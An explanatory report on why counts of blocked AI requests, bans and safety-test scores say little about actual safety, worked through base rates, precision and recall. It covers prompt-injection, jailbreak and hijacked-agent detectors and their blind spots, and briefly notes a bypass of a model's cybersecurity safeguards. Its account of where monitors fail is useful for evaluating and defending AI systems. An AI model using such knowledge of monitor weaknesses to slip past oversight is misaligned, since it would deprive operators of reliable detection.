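# What counts of blocked attacks and filtered outputs reveal about the safety of AI systems

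## What is counted, and what safety depends on

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. Its public page of enforcement data, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), opens with this figure. AI companies and security vendors publish many similar numbers, including counts of requests blocked, outputs flagged, accounts banned, and safety tests passed. They offer these numbers as evidence about safety, so it matters what readers can justifiably infer from them.

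The 11.4 million bans show that Anthropic removes accounts on a very large scale, but not whether anyone is safer as a result. Anthropic bans accounts for harmful uses, for other breaches of its terms of service, and for using Claude from regions it does not serve. The page does not split the total by reason, so someone who signed up from the wrong country counts the same as someone who wanted help with a weapon. It also does not give the number of active accounts for comparison, or estimate how many harmful users kept their access. It does report 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans.

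### Where the filters sit

In this report, a filter is any automated check that blocks, reroutes or flags requests to an AI system or the system's outputs. Most filters are classifiers, models trained to sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. Filters work alongside other layers of protection, and each layer has its own kind of published statistic.

The innermost layer is the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) calls this "safety-by-design" and distinguishes it from "safety by operation", which covers classifiers and action against accounts. In system cards, the reports released with new models, developers publish compliance percentages, which measure how often the model behaved as its safety policy requires on a set of test prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance,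 gives the model 0.998 on a test of severe biology requests, where 1 would mean a safe response every time, and 0.978 on harmless biology requests that it should answer.

Classifiers around the model read what the user sends, what the model writes, or both. OpenAI runs them in two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about where the response falls in a list of threats, and blocks it if the risk is high. The fast classifier can therefore flag a conversation that the slower model allows, so counts of flags and blocks from the same system may differ widely. Netskope, a security vendor, provides a display for companies that screen their employees' use of AI applications. According to its documentation, this *AI Guardrails Dashboard* keeps separate totals for what the filter detected, what it blocked, and what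 it flagged but allowed.

Some systems hand a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers flagged requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and those requests went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. The published figure was the share of sessions in which the safeguards triggered, which averaged less than 5%. Classifiers can also intervene in ways that may not be counted as blocks. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes "response steering", in which the system adds instructions for Claude when a classifier detects, for example, a possible attempt to generate spam.

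Other checks run after the conversation. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread across many requests. It also summarizes individual conversations and looks for patterns across an account. These checks mostly produce case reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including an espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European governments. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and says they "aren't typical misuse".

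Account bans are the outermost layer, and the totals at this layer cover bans, appeals and overturned decisions. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", since valuable defensive work in computer security can look like an attack. Only a small fraction of banned accounts are studied closely. For one analysis of AI-enabled cyberattacks, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber-related violations over the year to March 2026, compared with 11.4 million bans in six months.

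### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

An item that reaches a filter is either harmful or harmless, and the filter either acts on it or lets it pass. For example, in August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons that it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On hundreds of synthetic test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct.

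Those three percentages are enough to reconstruct the make-up of the test. With no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. Errors came to 3.8% of all prompts and misses to 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the test set must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). Scaled to 1,000 prompts, the result looks like this:

| | Filter acts | Filter lets it pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
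| Harmful | True positive: 693 | False negative, or miss: 38 |
| Harmless | False positive: 0 | True negative: 269 |

Recall is the share of true attacks that the filter catches, here 693 of 731, or 94.8%. The miss rate is the remaining 5.2%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly acts on, here 0 of 269. Precision is the share of the filter's actions that were correct, here 693 of 693, or 100%. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are harmful, which was 73% in the test. It must be far lower in real traffic, since Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, and most of those are about energy, medicine or the news. When the base rate falls, precision can fall sharply even if the filter's recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

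A block count is the sum of the left-hand column, so it combines true and false positives and leaves out the 38 misses. In a test, the misses can be counted because whoever wrote the prompts knows which were harmful. In live traffic, a miss looks like ordinary use in the logs until somebody finds it by other means.

Live traffic also produced false positives, which the test had not. During a period of news about the Middle East, the nuclear classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic recognised them as harmless when a further check summarised the flagged conversations together. If the company had published a raw count of flags for those weeks, the count would have risen because of the news.

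Most classifiers give each item a score and act above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and stops more harmless requests. An outside test of OpenAI's models shows the usual direction of the trade. The evaluator SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Over the same step, the share of harmless requests that went through fell from 99% to 95.3%. In the terms above, the miss rate dropped from 33.8% to 17.1% while the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 4.7%. (The two models differ in more than a threshold, and SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals.)

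Companies deliberately change what their filters block, which changes the counts. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that most were innocent, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own testing, and that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content (work that could be used for good or harm). Someone who saw only the drop in fallbacks in August 2026 could not have known whether misuse had fallen, the filter had become worse, or, as Anthropic reports, the filter had stopped triggering on people who wanted their lab results explained.

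### The unit of the count

Suppose one attacker opens one account, uses it in five sessions and sends 200 harmful requests, all of which the filter blocks. A company would correctly report 1 if it counts accounts, 5 if it counts sessions and 200 if it counts requests. The figures already mentioned also use different units. Anthropic counts banned accounts and reports its Fable 5 fallbacks as a share of sessions, while Netskope counts "distinct transactions", treating each prompt and each response as a separate item. Readers therefore can't add these figures together or use them to rank the companies.

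Counting blocked requests also gives more weight to attackers who keep trying after a refusal. An attacker who gives up after one refusal adds 1 to the total, while one who rewords the request 199 times and is refused each time adds 200, although each is only one attacker.

In real cases, the counts can differ far more depending on the unit. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The same activity could be counted by laboratory, account or exchange. Banning every account would have added about 24,000 to the ban total without necessarily stopping the copying. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Anthropic says of such networks, "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

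A count of blocked attacks can also miss an attack that is spread over several requests. OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats includes the possibility that a user combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. A filter that checks each request separately may block none of them, so the attack would not be counted.

A block rate also depends on whether it counts requests or attackers. If a filter has 94.8% recall per request and each attempt is independent, the chance that it blocks all of 40 harmful requests is 0.948 to the power of 40, or about 12%. It would therefore stop only about 12% of attackers who make 40 requests and need just one harmful answer. OpenAI argues that the assumption of a single useful answer is wrong for biological weapons, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.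 It is therefore less worried about one response getting past one layer. How much a per-request rate understates the danger depends on how many answers the harm requires.

### What risk depends on

The harm to be expected from misuse over some period depends on four things, which can be written as a product:

*expected harm = A × m × U × S*

| Factor | Meaning | What a block count tells about it |
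| --- | --- | --- |
| A, serious attempts | How many people or groups really try to cause harm | A part: the attempts that the filter stopped, mixed with much else |
| m, share that gets through | The share of those attempts that get past every layer | Only the stopped side; the misses are absent |
| U, added help | How far the output raises the chance of success, compared with other sources | Nothing |
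| S, severity | How bad the result is if the attempt succeeds | Nothing, unless the company sorts the count by type of harm |

Multiplying averages is a simplification, because skilled and well-funded attackers are likely to get through more often and do more damage when they do. A careful estimate would add up the risk from each attempt separately. The product still shows how weakly a block count is related to risk. The number of blocked serious attempts is *A × (1 − m)*, and the published figure also includes false positives, repeated tries and requests made out of idle curiosity.

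The count may even include prompts from the company's own staff. Anthropic's internal testers sent deliberately alarming prompts as part of their routine work, unaware that the nuclear classifier was already running, and it flagged them. Anthropic reasonably took this as a sign that the classifier worked. The flags were true positives by the definitions above, but the prompts were not serious attempts, and stopping them made nobody safer.

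Uplift, the field's term for this added help, is the factor outsiders most easily forget. Anthropic defines it as assistance toward serious harm that a person could not have received from other sources, such as an internet search. In its reports on past misuse, the company uses the word to mean how much more harm was caused with AI than would have been caused without it. Under either definition, a filter can fail with almost no increase in risk if the output it lets through provides little uplift.

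Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, the US government imposed export controls after learning of it, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic reports that many less capable models could find the same software flaws that the bypass had exposed. In one case the bypass had also yielded code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but others with access to those models can check it. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. If Anthropic is right that the bypass added little to what other models could already do, the new classifier blocks more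 requests but has barely changed the risk.

Severity varies even more widely. OpenAI plans against scenarios that include attacks on industrial control systems and an intrusion into international finance with losses in the billions. At the other end, Netskope's sample data lists "green" and "blue" among the keywords that most often set off its filter, and its documentation suggests that customers use such results to refine their keyword lists. A blocked step toward either of OpenAI's scenarios and a blocked sentence about a colour would each add one to a plain total.

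### Two readings of the same numbers

On the favourable reading, block counts show that defences are stopping threats, and a larger count means more harm averted. This reading appears in Netskope's documentation, which calls the number of blocked items "a core policy efficacy metric" and says that security teams use it to check that real-time protection is working. There is a reasonable argument for it, since each correct block interrupts something. OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create friction, and if a weapon takes dozens of successful exchanges to develop, every interruption delays the attacker. A filter that reported no blocks on a busy service would rightly alarm its operators.

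Sceptics read the same counts as a record of filter activity. On this view, the counts rise and fall with the number of users, where the threshold is set, the news and the persistence of a few individuals, and cannot be used to distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. Netskope's own text gives this view some support by listing growing AI use and new policy triggers, along with new attack patterns, as possible reasons for a rise in detections. Researchers who build filters also tend to judge them by other measures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on classifiers intended for production use, bases its case for robustness on more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers, and on how often and how quickly they found a weakness.

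If the sceptics are right, block counts are vanity metrics when companies offer them as evidence of safety. A vanity metric is a number that looks like success but would not change if the goal were being missed, so the label depends on the goal. A block count is a useful check that a filter is switched on, because it would drop to zero if the filter failed outright. To be evidence of safety, it should also reflect a decline in a filter that keeps running but gets worse. If the count tracks activity rather than protection, the filter could begin to miss twice as many attacks while the published number holds steady or even grows.

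## Why the same count fits a safe and an unsafe system

Two short formulas show how a block count can hold steady while misses double. Suppose a service receives *N* requests in a month with a base rate of *p*, and its filter has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*. The service then receives *Np* attacks and blocks *Npr* of them. It also receives *N(1 − p)* harmless requests and blocks *N(1 − p)f* of those. The block count *B* is the sum:

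*B = N[pr + (1 − p)f]*

The misses, *M*, are the attacks left over:

*M = Np(1 − r)*

If a company publishes its block count and its total traffic, readers can calculate *B/N*, the share of traffic that the filter blocked. They can't work out *p*, *r* and *f* from that one number, because many combinations of the three produce the same block rate. Those combinations imply very different numbers of misses.

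### Two systems with 10,000 blocks each

Here are two systems that would publish identical figures. Each receives 1,000,000 requests and blocks 10,000 of them.

| | Low-attack system | High-attack system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks received | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Attacks blocked | 900 | 9,020 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,100 | 980 |
| **Total blocked** | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| **Attacks missed** | **100** | **10,980** |
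| Recall | 90% | 45.1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.91% | 0.10% |
| Precision | 9% | 90.2% |

The high-attack system lets through about 110 times as many attacks. But its filter looks better to anyone who inspects the blocked requests, because nine in ten of them are attacks. In the low-attack system, nine in ten blocks are mistakes, so its users probably complain more.

A count of 10,000 blocks rules out very little by itself. All 10,000 could be false positives on a service that nobody attacked, or the 990,000 unblocked requests could all be attacks. Neither is plausible, but readers need information beyond the count to dismiss either one.

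An audit of the blocked requests can't show how many attacks got through. Suppose the company running the low-attack system checks all 10,000 blocked requests and reports that 900 were attacks. That result is consistent with a recall of 90% and 100 missed attacks, or a recall of 9% and 9,100 missed attacks. The audit gives the product *pr*, but not *p* and *r* separately.

The same table shows how a failing filter can go unnoticed. If recall in the low-attack system drops from 90% to 80%, misses double from 100 to 200, but the block count falls only 1%, from 10,000 to 9,900. A drop that small would be indistinguishable from normal monthly variation in traffic.

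### What can make a count rise

Suppose the high-attack system reports 12,000 blocks the following month, a rise of 20%. At least six different events could have produced that figure.

| Cause | What happened | Attacks missed (previously 10,980) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More attacks | 4,435 extra attacks arrived, and recall stayed at 45.1% | 13,415 |
| More traffic | Attacks and harmless requests both grew by 20% | 13,176 |
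| Duplicate attempts | Attackers re-sent 2,000 blocked requests, and the filter blocked them all again | 10,980 |
| Harmless requests that look like attacks | The filter wrongly blocked 2,000 more of them | 10,980 |
| Lower threshold | The filter caught 1,000 more attacks and wrongly blocked 1,000 more harmless requests | 9,980 |
| Better recall | The filter caught 2,000 more attacks, with no extra false positives | 8,980 |

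The published count is 12,000 in every row, but misses rise by more than a fifth in the worst case and fall by almost a fifth in the best. In practice, several of these causes occur in the same month, and some offset each other. Dividing the count by total traffic removes most of the effect of growth, but the other five causes remain.

Companies sometimes publicly acknowledge one of these causes. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives as we refine these classifiers". The number of blocks could therefore rise during that work even if attacks did not increase.

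The same arithmetic applies in a much larger case, where the filter scans training data instead of requests. Amazon scans images and videos from the public web for known child sexual abuse material before it trains its models on them. It reports matches to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects such reports. In 2025 the scan produced 1,098,047 matches. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026) said the company chose an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. People then reviewed the matches and, by Amazon's account of the year's reports, verified 4,376, about one in 250. Amazon counted the other 99.60% as false positives and retracted those 1,093,671 reports.

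Before the retraction, the matches had inflated a public statistic. NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's scan and "contained no actionable information". News coverage had treated an earlier total of 485,000 as a measure of AI-generated abuse material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* objected that the reports overwhelmingly concerned the vetting of training data, and that many might not be abuse material. Amazon's review later confirmed that many were not. The review also established the scan's precision, which few published counts allow. But people had checked only what the scan flagged, so the review could not show how much abuse material the scan had missed.

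### Precision and Bayes' rule

Amazon's result looks like the work of a very bad detector. It could also come from a fairly good one, if what it looks for is rare enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, shows how. It turns recall, the chance that the filter blocks an attack, into precision, the chance that a blocked request is an attack:

*P(attack | blocked) = P(blocked | attack) × P(attack) / P(blocked)*

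On the right-hand side, the first term is *r*, the second is *p*, and the probability that the filter blocks a request is *B/N*, which the first identity has already supplied. So:

*precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f]*

It is often easier to compare true blocks with false ones directly:

*true blocks / false blocks = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / f]*

The first bracket describes the traffic and the second describes the filter. If attacks become ten times rarer and the filter stays the same, the ratio of true to false blocks falls about tenfold.

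In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied Bayes' rule to software that searches a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in. He starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test finds 99 of the 100 sick people and wrongly flags 9,999 healthy ones. A person who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

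Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, which writes about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That makes 100,000 events of ten records each, of which two are intrusions. The results depend heavily on the false-positive rate:

- A detector that catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 100,000 has a precision of 66%.
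- If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, precision drops to 58%.
- If it catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. The two real alarms are then lost among roughly 100 false ones each day.

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high for an intrusion detector. Axelsson concluded that such detectors are limited much more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise intrusions. He imagined a site with one security officer, who also had other duties. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false, though he noted that nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection. When he compared published test results with his requirement, several detectors had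 false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best came close to meeting it, but the systems in one of the main evaluations did much worse on attacks that were new to them.

He acknowledges that his base rate is an assumption, and he treats all intrusions as one kind of event. He also says that proving detectors cannot meet the standard would take as much further work as proving that they can. But the formula does not depend on his numbers, and anyone with a better estimate of the base rate can substitute it.

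Axelsson also calculated how likely an event is to be harmless when it raises no alarm. When attacks are rare, almost everything that passes is harmless, whatever the filter's recall, so a high share of harmless requests among those that pass doesn't show that the filter catches most attacks. That share is 99.99% in the low-attack system above and still 98.9% in the high-attack system, where the filter misses more than half of all attacks.

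Axelsson's detector alerts a person, who may learn to ignore it, but a chatbot filter usually acts by itself. If its precision is low, it turns ordinary users away and adds each refusal to the block count. At 2% precision, 98 of every 100 blocks in the published total would be harmless requests.

### Recent detectors at low base rates

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) quantifies this effect for AI systems. Shire and Kim tested seven detectors of prompt injection, text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. They used 40,479 labelled prompts and fixed every threshold before running the stress tests. Their best detector, a version of the language model DeBERTa-v3 that they had trained for the task, scored 0.988 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. They then calculated what the precision of this detector,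 and of a second one built on the smaller model DistilBERT, would be if attacks were rarer.

| Harmless requests to attacks | 90:10 | 99:1 | 999:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.893 | 0.431 | 0.070 |
| DistilBERT | 0.813 | 0.284 | 0.038 |

The ratio formula reproduces the first row. For DeBERTa-v3, *r/f* is about 75. With nine harmless requests for every attack, 75 divided by 9 gives about eight true blocks for each false one. With 999 harmless requests for every attack, the same filter makes about 13 false blocks for each true one. Shire and Kim regard the 999:1 scenario as the realistic one, but they did not measure how common injections are in live traffic.

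*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from another field, a defence against callers who use AI-generated voices or faces to impersonate someone. The defence stops 90% of attacks and, in its ordinary version, leaves 99% of legitimate interactions undisturbed. The paper calculates the results for 100,000 interactions. The totals below add its figures for prevented attacks to those for interventions in legitimate interactions.

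| Base rate | Legitimate interactions left alone | Attacks | Attacks prevented | False interventions | Total interventions | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 1,890 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 100 | 90 | 999 | 1,089 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 100 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47.4% |

Between the second row and the third, attacks become ten times rarer, but total interventions fall by only 7%. When attacks are rare, the total mostly measures the volume of legitimate traffic. In the last row, a better defence stops the same 90 attacks with 83% fewer interventions than the ordinary version, so anyone who took the total as a measure of protection would conclude that protection had fallen sharply.

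Even the 90 prevented attacks may overstate the benefit, because some people would have refused the caller's request anyway. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the results with those of a group that has no defence.

### Which harmless cases the filter meets

In practice, *f* depends on which harmless requests people send, so it isn't the fixed property of the filter that we have assumed so far. The same filter may rarely block one group's harmless requests but constantly block another's.

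In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or payment services. Instructions planted in something an agent reads can hijack it, and the detectors look for signs of this in the record of the agent's actions. Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven earlier evaluations. Where the test sets mixed attacks with normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

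Their own main test used AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions. The test portion held 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary harmless ones and 225 "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from hijacked ones. They set each threshold on training data so that it would flag 80% of the attacks there, then calculated results for a world in which 2% of sessions are hijacked. For 1,000 sessions, 20 of them hijacked, four of the detectors compare as follows (the split into true and false alerts follows from their published rates):

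| What the detector reads | Total alerts | Hijacked sessions caught | False alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General behaviour, such as number of steps | 294 | 16 | 278 |
| Behaviour and which tools the agent used | 203 | 15 | 188 |
| Behaviour and the order of the tool calls | 58 | 14 | 44 |
| Full text of the session | 15 | 15 | 0 |

All four detectors monitor the same sessions and catch between 14 and 16 of the 20 attacks, but their alert totals differ by a factor of almost 20. A vendor selling the first detector could advertise 294 alerts against a rival's 15, but it would offer practically the same protection, along with 278 false alarms.

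The perfect score in the last row is misleading too. The synthetic sessions contained wording that revealed their category, and the full-text detector had learned to recognize it. Abbasi and colleagues then ran the detector on a different benchmark, AgentDojo, with 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 harmless ones. The detector raised no alerts, so an operator watching only the alert count would have seen no sign of the hijackings.

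They also examined how much the choice of harmless cases affects precision. The detector in the second row flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 if all harmless sessions are ordinary, 0.076 with the test set's mixture, and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. Precision therefore varies threefold even though the filter and the attack rate stay the same.

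AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta evaluated on AgentDojo, varied even more. It uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as that model, it caught 87% to 88% of hijacked sessions on both benchmarks, but it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, it would raise about 55 alerts per 1,000 sessions on AgentDojo and 324 on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues had few harmless AgentDojo sessions, analysed recorded benchmark sessions rather than live traffic, and did not test attackers who adapt.

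Prompt-injection detectors similarly flag many harmless prompts about security. Shire and Kim collected 872 such prompts from public datasets. Their DeBERTa-v3 detector flagged 31.4% of them, compared with 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the ordinary test. If one in a hundred harmless requests were about security, total false positives would rise by about a quarter. The simplest detector in the study assigned an 85% probability of attack to a request for help writing instructions that resist hijacking.

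More training nearly eliminated false positives, but only on test prompts that resembled the training examples. Shire and Kim made 419 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts and added them to the training data. False positives then fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar homemade prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public datasets. A developer who tested only on the homemade prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Shire and Kim stress that these test sets are deliberately difficult and that the rates are not forecasts for any particular service.

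Developers usually choose a threshold by testing the filter on harmless examples, so the choice of examples is a safety decision. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this choice using detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what it has learned to refuse. They tested four detectors that read the model's internal signals, plus a simple check of the text, on four openly available chat models and twelve families of known jailbreaks. For each combination, they set the threshold so that 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, would trigger the detector. They then applied that threshold to 500 harmless prompts typed by real users.

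One detector, MTK, had a false-positive rate of 11.6% to 27.2% on those real prompts, depending on the model, which is 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended 5%. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%. When a threshold is set using only 200 prompts, a rate of up to about 9% could arise by chance, but most combinations exceeded that too.

Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to around 5% but reduced detection. On the Llama-2 model, MTK's average recall across the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57%. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, including 1,000 attacks spread evenly over the twelve families. With the threshold from the curated prompts, MTK would block about 237,000 requests and miss 35 attacks. With the corrected threshold, it would block about 55,000 requests and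 miss 430 attacks. The published count of blocks would fall by more than three quarters because far fewer legitimate requests would be blocked, but about twelve times as many attacks would get through.

A small change in the threshold can also raise recall sharply. For one jailbreak family on Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues used small, older models and attackers who did not adapt, so the exact rates probably don't apply to commercial filters. Commercial filters very likely still depend on their calibration data, because any threshold chosen on one kind of harmless traffic can behave differently on another.

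### When low precision is acceptable

A low-precision filter can still be useful, because whether to block depends on how much harm each kind of error does as well as on probabilities. If a missed attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile when more than about one block in 1,001 is correct. By that standard, the DeBERTa-v3 detector, with 7% precision at 999:1, would be well worth running. Ho and colleagues make the same argument about bank transfers. Many false alarms may be acceptable if the response is to call someone back before a large payment, but not if it is to cut off routine calls. They add that a defence can be limited to high-value requests, which raises the base rate of attacks among the requests it checks and therefore its precision.

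The harm from a false positive in Amazon's scan depends on what happens to the flagged picture. Deleting a harmless picture from an enormous training set makes almost no difference, so an over-inclusive threshold makes sense for that purpose. But Amazon also sent flagged pictures to NCMEC as suspected child abuse, and the false positives added more than a million useless reports to the year's total.

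Some AI companies have reduced the burden of false alarms on users. Anthropic passes flagged Fable 5 requests to a weaker model. It also doesn't charge for most requests that it blocks before Claude begins to respond. The exceptions are biology, distillation and frontier AI development, the categories where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Anthropic defends its original, very broad biology filter by saying that the alternative was to delay the model's general release until the safeguards were much better. That is a reasonable defence, although some of the burden fell on the biologists whose questions the filter blocked.

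A second check can also compensate for low precision in the first. Suppose the low-attack system sends its 10,000 flagged requests to a slower, more careful reviewer that recognises 95% of the attacks among them and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless requests. The reviewer confirms 855 attacks and 182 harmless requests, which raises precision from 9% to 82%, and it reads only 1% of the traffic. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter that flags 5.4% of harmless prompts at its default threshold and sends uncertain cases, those with scores near the threshold, to a person or a slower model. For ordinary intrusion detection, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all.

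A second check makes it less clear what to count, because the same system could truthfully report 10,000 flagged requests or 1,037 confirmed ones. The check also lowers recall slightly, because the reviewer releases 45 of the 900 attacks the filter caught, raising misses from 100 to 145. The reviewer never sees the original 100 because the filter let them through as ordinary traffic. Someone has to search the allowed requests to find them, for instance by checking a random sample.

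## Compliance percentages and block rates on fixed test sets

The builders of a fixed test set already know which prompts are harmful, so they don't have to search for them. To produce a compliance percentage, a developer runs the model on prompts that call for a refusal or some other safe response. A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model, decides whether each answer followed the safety policy, and the percentage is the share that did. A filter's block rate on known attacks comes from a similar test, but it needs no grader because the filter either blocks a prompt or lets it through.

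The result depends heavily on which prompts the developer picks and which safeguards it leaves on. For the main safety test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI used difficult conversations based on real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. It switched off the surrounding filters to test the model by itself. In a separate test for users under 18, it kept the protections for minors on. OpenAI warns that error rates on the main test are "not representative of average production traffic". A 95% score on such a test doesn't mean that 5% of the model's everyday answers are unsafe, or that 95% of determined attackers would fail.

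The same model can have more than one score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt (the standing instructions that a service gives its model) includes safety instructions, than when reached directly through the programming interface without a system prompt.

### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% on OpenAI's tests of prompt injection through outside content such as web pages, up from 96.23%. When scores are this high, the failure rate is easier to interpret than the pass rate. The score rose by less than four percentage points, but the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

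The model scored 99.99% on a related test in which users try to override a developer's instructions. OpenAI describes that test as saturated, meaning scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly distinguish one good model from another. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

Harder prompts make the differences visible again, but they can also exaggerate them. OpenAI's *path to astra* gives a refusal rate of 91.5% on cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI says that attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to score lower.

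Testing models on prompts that one of them is known to have failed can make equally safe models look very different. If two such models each fail on a random 10% of 10,000 prompts, and a tester keeps only the 1,000 that the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI took half of its fixed jailbreak prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training. This helps to show that Astra has learned more than to recognise its training examples, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. If the cybersecurity prompts were collected in the same way, the gap between 59% and 91.5% shows that Astra resists many attacks that used to work, but probably overstates how much safer it is against attacks in general.

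### What a perfect score leaves open

A model that passes every prompt in a test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is *q*, its chance of passing all *n* independent prompts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which this chance drops to 5%. For small failure rates, that value is almost exactly 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

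| Prompts passed without a failure | Failure rate still compatible with the result | Successes in a million similar attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts on average would get a perfect score on a 3,000-prompt test about one time in twenty. A few observed failures raise the upper limit on the true failure rate. A system that fails on two of 1,000 prompts scores 99.8%, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

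The rule assumes that the prompts are independent, but test prompts often aren't. A developer can turn 30 basic requests into 3,000 prompts by rewording each one 100 times. If the model responds to all versions of a request in the same way, the test amounts to 30 trials, and a perfect score is consistent with a failure rate as high as about 10%.

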